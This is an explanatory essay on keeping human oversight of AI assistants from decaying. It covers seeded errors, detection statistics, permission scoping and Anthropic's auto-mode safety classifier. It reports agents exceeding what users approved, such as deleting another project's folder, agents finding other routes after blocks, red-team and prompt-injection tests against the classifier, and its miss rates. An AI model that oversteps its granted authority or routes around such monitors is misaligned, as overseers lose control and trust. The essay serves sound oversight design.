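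The distance between early and late comments seems less useful for monitoring habituation than Yu and colleagues claim. The classifier learned to recognise late comments, but nobody had established that the people who wrote them were paying less attention. Comments written in the same week also tend to concern the same code, so a reviewer's comments would drift in much the same way after a move from the login page to the payment system. The researchers found that the mix of topics changed with experience.

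Changes in the approval rate tended to come before changes in how often comments named specific code, and there was only weak evidence of the reverse. A team that watched the wording of comments for early warning would probably learn of a change after it had appeared in the approvals.

Text-based detectors also cannot analyse comments that were never written, and the earlier study found that reviewers wrote fewer comments. A reviewer who closely reads half as many changes, but writes her usual comments on those, would pass every test of language. A SOC would have even less text to analyse, because analysts often approve a verdict with a single click.

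### How can the team find errors that got through?

None of these methods identifies which verdicts were wrong. Blind re-review is one way to find out. A second analyst investigates a random sample of closed alerts from the raw logs, without seeing the assistant's summary or the first verdict. This keeps a wrong "safe" verdict from swaying the second analyst, as it swayed people in Bono's phishing trial. If the two analysts disagree, a third can decide, since the second may be mistaken.

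The second analyst's verdict is also a rough substitute for the verdict the first analyst would have reached alone, which is the missing $y^{H}$ in the definition of reliance.

The sample has to be random. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions that used its automated check instead. But it drew these from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the figures don't measure how common such harm is in ordinary use. Similarly, a SOC that re-examined only the tickets customers had complained about would learn nothing about the rest. To catch errors of omission, its sample should include alerts that nobody opened.

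Random sampling takes a lot of work, though. If 1% of closed alerts contain an uncaught error, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Measuring an analyst's catch rate, the share of the assistant's errors that she notices, requires reviewing far more alerts. If the assistant is wrong about 2% of alerts, the team would have to re-review about 5,150 to find 103 of its errors. At 15 minutes each, that would take nearly 1,300 hours.

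### What can airport screening teach about planted errors?

Planting the errors takes less work. To create a seeded error, the team copies an old alert whose cause it knows, attaches a plausible but wrong summary, and puts it in the analyst's queue. If she approves the summary, software should withdraw the ticket before anyone acts on it.

Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener finds it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls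 below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

The method can detect a decline over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study that used projected threats at airport checkpoints and found that performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high. That drop reflects fatigue within a shift, but the same kind of records could cover months.

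Planted defects also show whether a check could have found the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, included a planted defect that made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone could sensibly test what happened to cancelled charges and still miss it. Of the 40 checks that an activity log would have counted, the study found that 35 could have revealed the planted defect and five examined plausible but unrelated risks.

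Participants in that study fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Practice could explain the rise, or participants may have suspected that another defect was coming. A SOC that takes its baseline from the first few seeds may therefore set it too low.

If software also reviews the assistant's work, the team should record who or what caught each planted flaw. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people. This is the right measure of overall safety, but it can hide a collapse in human checking. Suppose an automated monitor catches 90% of planted flaws and analysts catch 17% of the rest, so that 8.3% get through. If the analysts' catch rate falls to 5%, the share getting through rises only to 9.5%, a change the team would hardly notice until the monitor failed.

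### Is she worse at spotting errors, or just more willing to approve?

A catch rate can fall for different reasons, and signal detection theory offers a way to separate them. For an analyst reviewing an assistant's proposals, the terms are:

- **Hit rate:** the share of wrong proposals that she rejects, which is her catch rate.
- **False-alarm rate:** the share of correct proposals that she rejects.
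- **Sensitivity:** how well she can tell wrong proposals from correct ones.
- **Response criterion:** how much evidence of a mistake she needs before she rejects a proposal. A higher criterion means that she approves more readily.

The theory assumes that each proposal gives her some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to draw a line somewhere. The standard measures are

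$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity, $c$ is the criterion, and $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1).

The team can estimate the hit rate from seeds and the false-alarm rate from proposals that a re-review has confirmed as correct. The table gives four invented cases and includes another measure of sensitivity, $d_a$.

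| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $d_a$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Later: more willing to approve | 60% | 8% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Later: worse at telling them apart | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Later: approves half without reading | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In both of the middle cases she misses twice as many errors as before, so the team can't distinguish them by the hit rate alone. It also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct proposals she rejects. That rate falls if she has simply become more willing to approve, and rises if she has lost skill or no longer understands the alerts.

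In the last case, the main subject of this section, she is as skilled as ever when she reads a proposal, but she reads only half of them. Her criterion goes up and her measured sensitivity goes down, which looks like a mixture of leniency and lost skill. The team could recognise what had happened only from the log of which sources she opened.

Even $d'$ can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 airport screeners to flag bags more readily. Their measured $d'$ fell, although an instruction shouldn't change anyone's ability to recognise a knife. The usual formula assumes that suspicion varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags, whereas dangerous items probably vary more, since some are much harder to spot than others. The alternative is

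$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(\text{hit rate}) - s\,z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

where $s$ allows for the unequal variation. With $s$ set to 0.6, the screeners' scores stayed constant. A second experiment with 124 screeners suggested 0.5, and the researchers recommend always reporting $d_a$ with that value next to $d'$.

This bias can hide drift. An analyst who approves more readily may keep a steady $d'$ while her real ability declines, as in the table's second row, where $d_a$ (with $s = 0.5$) falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier recommended using another measure, $A'$, alongside $d'$ in airport testing, but Sterchi and colleagues found that it had the same weakness. Values of $s$ from X-ray images may not apply to written summaries, so a SOC would be wise to calculate both $d'$ and $d_a$ and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

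### How many seeded errors does it take?

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in catch rate from 17% to 5%, the change that Anthropic reported among its testers. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of seeds it needs in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

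The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With $p_1 = 0.17$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, this gives $7.84 \times 0.1886 / 0.0144$, or about 103 seeds before and 103 after.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeds per period | One analyst, one seed a week | Twelve analysts, one seed each a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 103 | About 4 years | 18 weeks |
| 80% to 60% | 79 | About 3 years | 14 weeks |
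| 80% to 40% | 20 | 40 weeks | 4 weeks |

The times cover both periods. One analyst tested weekly can't be judged within a year unless her catch rate falls sharply, but a team of 12 can get some useful information about its overall performance in a few months. Research on airport screeners suggests that a similar number of tests, about 100 projected images per person, is needed to measure an individual's performance reliably.

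The formula treats every seed as an independent test, which isn't quite true when the same person answers many of them. The team should also compare the same analysts in both periods, because staff changes can shift the average.

Twelve seeds a quarter are too few to judge an individual analyst. An analyst who catches three of 12 has a measured rate of 25%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If the team retrained everyone who caught fewer than eight, an analyst with a true catch rate of 80% would fail through bad luck in about one quarter out of every 14. With 12 such analysts, the team would wrongly retrain nearly one person per quarter on average.

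### What does the monitoring cost?

Detecting drift means recording how long named people look at their screens, and many will reasonably object. Managers could also use the records to decide pay or dismissals, but the records are far too noisy for that. A team can limit the harm by telling analysts what it logs, publishing only team figures, and letting each analyst see her own. Yu and colleagues suggest a dashboard of this sort, which would show reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside later defects in the code they approved. The defects matter because reviewers who saw only their approval rate might just learn to reject more.

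Once analysts know which figures matter, they can improve them without improving their work. They may open logs that they don't read, much as the Tesla drivers learned how little the reminders required. Or they may reject anything slightly odd in order to catch the seeds, which is another reason to track false alarms. Colleagues can also warn each other when a seed appears.

Seeds can also be recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one airport, where screeners found 88% of such images in ordinary work. The raters judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat sat at an impossible angle or because it was somewhere no attacker would put it, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images in which the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Since unrealistic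 images are probably easier to spot, the researchers think the hit rate overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it useful for comparisons, because screeners who do well on projected images also do well on their certification test.

A SOC's seeds would have similar faults if one person wrote all the false summaries in the same style. Real mistakes that the team has found through re-review make better seeds, at least until an update stops the assistant from making that kind of mistake. If the team uses new seeds each period, a lower catch rate in June may only mean that June's seeds were harder. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured a threat image's difficulty by the percentage of its appearances that screeners missed. A SOC could do the same and use equally difficult seeds in each period, but it would have to reuse seeds to measure their difficulty, and each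 reuse makes it more likely that somebody will remember them.

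## What slows or reverses the drift?

A team that has detected drift can change the assistant, the screens people use to review its work, or how the team organises that work. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly in single sessions. Such tests can show that a measure reduces over-reliance at first, but not whether it still does after six months, when people may be as used to the measure as they are to the assistant.

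### What can the assistant do?

An assistant could flag uncertain answers, but language models tend to sound confident. Ibrahim and colleagues note that readers take a plain statement as a confident one, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. They propose training models to express uncertainty, in words or as a score, though a reliable score is harder to compute for a language model than for older systems that predicted a single label.

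Suppose the assistant marks 20 of its 200 monthly verdicts as uncertain, and three of its four errors are among them. The analyst can find those three by checking 20 alerts instead of 200. But the fourth error is not marked, and she may accept it for that reason. In Microsoft's phishing trial, a wrong "safe" label had a similar effect.

Showing evidence makes an assistant's work easier to check, as the screenshots did at the university SOC, although analysts there also delegated more once they had them. Explanations have worked less well. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reviews experiments in which people followed an AI's bad advice even after seeing its reasons. It suggests that people often take an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of working through it. A screenshot of a log at least comes from outside the assistant, whereas the assistant generates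 the explanation itself and can repeat the same mistake there.

The assistant can also stop to ask questions. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic thinks this suggests that Claude Code has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Claude Code's planning mode may affect the figures.

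In 35% of the stops the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access, so many of the stops weren't warnings of a possible mistake. The agent asked about a vague request in 13% and sought approval before acting in 11%. The study didn't test whether these questions kept users attentive over time, and an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

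Ibrahim and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, which is to tell users when the model changes so that they know when to adjust their expectations. A SOC could go further and return to checking every verdict for a week or two after each update. That wouldn't stop the drift, but it would keep people from applying what they learned about one version to the next.

### Does it help to decide first?

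A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before accepting an answer. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions for AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. The forcing functions worked as follows:

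- One group chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it.
- Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- A third saw the suggestion only after clicking a button.

Two other groups saw the suggestion immediately, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence percentage whenever it was low. The last group had no AI.

People with a forcing function over-relied less than those who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This matters for a tool that people use every day, because they will look for a way around a step they dislike. The forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the analysts most inclined to skip a check might benefit least.

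Having the analyst commit to a verdict first also gives a SOC $y^{H}$, the verdict she would have reached alone, which is the missing term in the definition of reliance. At three minutes an alert, this would take her ten hours a month for all 200 alerts, or half an hour for only the ten administrator alerts. She could type "benign" without looking at the alert, so the team would need to compare her first verdicts with the correct ones.

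### Are plans easier to review than single actions?

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic. A plan describes the task in ordinary language, and the reviewer sees it before the agent has done the work, when changing course is still easy.

The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance, though. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to refuse a harmless command. There are also far more commands than plans. If a task involves one plan and 40 permission prompts, these rates imply 0.39 rejected plans and 1.2 rejected commands per task. Reviewing the one plan therefore produces about a third as many rejections as reviewing all 40 prompts, which makes it an efficient use of her attention. But a dangerous step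 can be as easy to miss in a plan as in a prompt, and the agent may later do something that wasn't in the plan.

People can also accept a bad plan because it reads well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forcing functions help prevent this. In sessions of about an hour, 214 online participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts that followed the plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

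No exercise clearly reduced over-reliance compared with having none, although the paper's abstract describes the assumptions exercise as the most effective. The group that did that exercise accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the only statistically significant difference was between that group and the one that did the what-if exercise.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no exercise, and people were more accurate on tasks with planted errors. The raw figures showed the opposite in both cases. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis, which would explain both reversals. If so, the assumptions exercise did help, but the paper as it stands is weak evidence for that.

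Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to what worked. They rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, but it didn't clearly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan first, while five went mainly to the draft and three consulted the plan when needed. A team that introduces plan approval should therefore show the plan before any finished work exists.

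Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. At that rate, someone who now approves 125 actions a day would approve one. Claude classified the actions, so the figure is approximate. A reversible mistake can also do damage if nobody notices it in time.

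### Can permissions have limits?

An agent's authority grows easily because users must usually choose between approving a single action and permanently approving all actions of that kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. They describe how "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's permissions, and they found no product with a principled way to both widen and narrow those permissions as the work changes.

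*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes the same three researchers, describes ConLeash, software that offers users narrower choices. If an agent tries to search for a price list, an ordinary "always allow" would let it search any folder from then on. ConLeash offers to allow searches in the sales folder only, so the agent has to ask again before searching the user's home folder. The software compares each new action with earlier approvals based on what information the action uses, how sensitive that information is, where it will go, and whether the action reads, changes or deletes anything.

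In a trial, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and an unscoped "always allow" in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary interface. ConLeash also let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

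Each standing permission here had a boundary, so having more of them did not necessarily give the agent more authority. The benefit depends on what people do when the agent reaches that boundary. Before the trial, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. If they treated the new prompts the same way, their permissions would widen again, one folder at a time. Those habits are also hard to reconcile with the 13.3% in the ordinary interface, so participants may have been more cautious in the trial than at work, and a few tasks can't show whether that caution would last.

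ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", but one would limit how many permissions accumulate. A developer who grants two standing permissions a month has 24 after a year if none expires. If each expires after 90 days, she never has more than about six. She would have to renew the ones she still needs, and might do so by reflex, but the ones she had forgotten would expire on their own.

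### What can the organisation do?

After studying code review, Yu and colleagues suggested rotating reviewers, but they didn't test the idea. Rotation should help if people have become habituated, because a change of work might restore their attention. It would do little for a team with too many alerts, and someone new to a set of alerts would lack the local knowledge that helped analysts at the university SOC correct the Companion.

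A team could test rotation on its own analysts by moving half of them to other alerts in March and the other half in May, then comparing how many planted errors each half caught in March and April. With six analysts in each half and one planted error per person each week, each half would face about 50 errors, enough to detect only a fairly large difference. The analysts who moved in March might also do worse at first because the alerts were unfamiliar.

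Regular work without the assistant is meant to preserve skill, but the evidence that it does is mostly indirect. In the investment game and the three-month chess-club experiment, people learned less when the AI's help was always available. These results suggest limiting when help is available, at least for people who are still learning.

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, so if AI caused their decline, mixing assisted and unassisted work wasn't enough to prevent it. Mixing the two might work better if people found out how they had done.

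A SOC could arrange this by choosing 20 of each analyst's 200 monthly alerts at random and hiding the assistant's summary until the analyst had recorded a verdict. At 15 minutes per alert, this would take each analyst five hours a month. A team of 12 would produce 240 independent verdicts a month to compare with the assistant's. If the assistant misjudges 2% of alerts, the 240 would include about five of its mistakes. The analysts would get both practice and a fresh estimate of the assistant's reliability, provided someone settled the disagreements and told them the answers.

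A team can also require an explicit decision before it gives an assistant more authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design choice, separate from its capability. For example, a team can keep a model from closing alerts by itself even if it is able to, and can adopt a better model without immediately giving it more permissions. The paper doesn't test whether such decisions slow drift. They can also leave people doing work by hand, as happened with the asset tool in Hahn and colleagues' study.

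Such a decision should rest on evidence about the particular work the team wants to hand over. Suppose the team will let the assistant close phishing alerts if fewer than 1% of its verdicts are wrong. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of getting 300 verdicts in a row right ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). So if the team reinvestigates 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors, it can be reasonably confident the rate is below 1%. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 470 verdicts in total, with no other errors, for the same confidence. For a limit of one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 verdicts without an error.

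The team should also record who is responsible for the decision and when the permission expires. To avoid NASA's mistake of judging each step only against the previous one, the team should list everything the assistant may now do and ask whether they would have agreed to the whole list at the start.

### Should software do the routine checking?

If people approve 97% of prompts and miss most of the dangerous ones, a company could stop asking for their approval. Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team, from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

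Anthropic describes how the check works:

1. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits to files in the project, which the user can review afterwards.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If it wants to block the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

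The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

The main case for auto mode comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers 13.6%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
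|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused only about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. This was a lower rate than usual for them, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands, and a typical tester's review would have added less than an independent check.

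The classifier also kept a steady block rate however long the session lasted, while the testers' refusal rate fell. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its view, what matters is whether people are in a position to step in.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000.

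Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands and ten are dangerous. At these rates, people who reviewed like the paid testers would let through eight or nine of the dangerous ones. The classifier would let through one or two and block about 40 harmless commands. A developer who caught 95% of the dangerous commands would do better than either, but she would have to read all 10,000 with equal care.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests it reports. In one, the research company Apollo attacked the classifier with invented cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in outside material. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded even with permission checks turned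 off, so the result is better evidence about the models' resistance to hijacking than about the classifier.

Li and colleagues, who are outside the company, tested whether auto mode stops actions that go beyond what the user has approved. They replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and counted 291 such actions, of which auto mode stopped six. In one case, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode treated this as an ordinary file operation. The researchers' own software, ConLeash, caught 278, but they had defined a violation by the same boundaries that ConLeash enforces. They acknowledge that auto mode is meant to block actions that are dangerous in themselves. The result still matters for drift because an agent's authority can expand through many actions that each look harmless.

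### Does reliance just move to the classifier?

An automated check shifts the developer's reliance from the agent to the classifier that catches the agent's mistakes. She also has less chance to learn how good the classifier is. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, so in most sessions she would see no sign of the classifier. When it does block something, the agent often finds another route without her. The actions the classifier wrongly allows look like all the others, and if she counts them as correct, she repeats the loop that made the assistant seem more reliable than it was.

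Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the classifier too, since both are language models. Anthropic has partly addressed this by hiding web pages, files and other outside material from the classifier, because attackers usually plant instructions there. Wang and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that a model can't reliably infer what a user wants from a vague request, because the request may not contain enough information. Anthropic's own results show this problem. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

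Wang and colleagues surveyed products in April 2026 and found none that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode has since come close to doing this for many routine commands, though it keeps some fixed rules and can go back to asking the user.

By the strategy standard, a developer who approves every prompt without reading it should still switch to auto mode, because the classifier catches far more than she does. Anthropic, however, calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully. The two developers need different settings, but a default gives them the same one unless they or their employer have chosen otherwise. The default also gives the agent more freedom without requiring the team to decide anything. On the Team plan, an administrator can at least make that decision by setting the mode for everyone.

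The new mode could also shift work to the people who review code. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Adopters may differ from other customers, but if the mode causes even part of that increase, reviewers have more code to check. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers handled the extra work mainly by approving more of it without comment.

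Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live production systems. This is sensible and would leave people with a few decisions that deserve their attention. But it assumes they will recognise a high-stakes change and still know how to judge it after months in which the classifier has handled nearly everything else.

A team can require a person to handle certain actions without relying on anyone's memory. Auto mode has a list of actions that its classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and customers can add their own. Someone has to leave auto mode or run the command manually to carry out a listed action. A security operations centre could add disabling accounts and deleting logs to the list, and occasionally plant a bad request for one of these actions to test whether the person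 who takes over still reads the requests.
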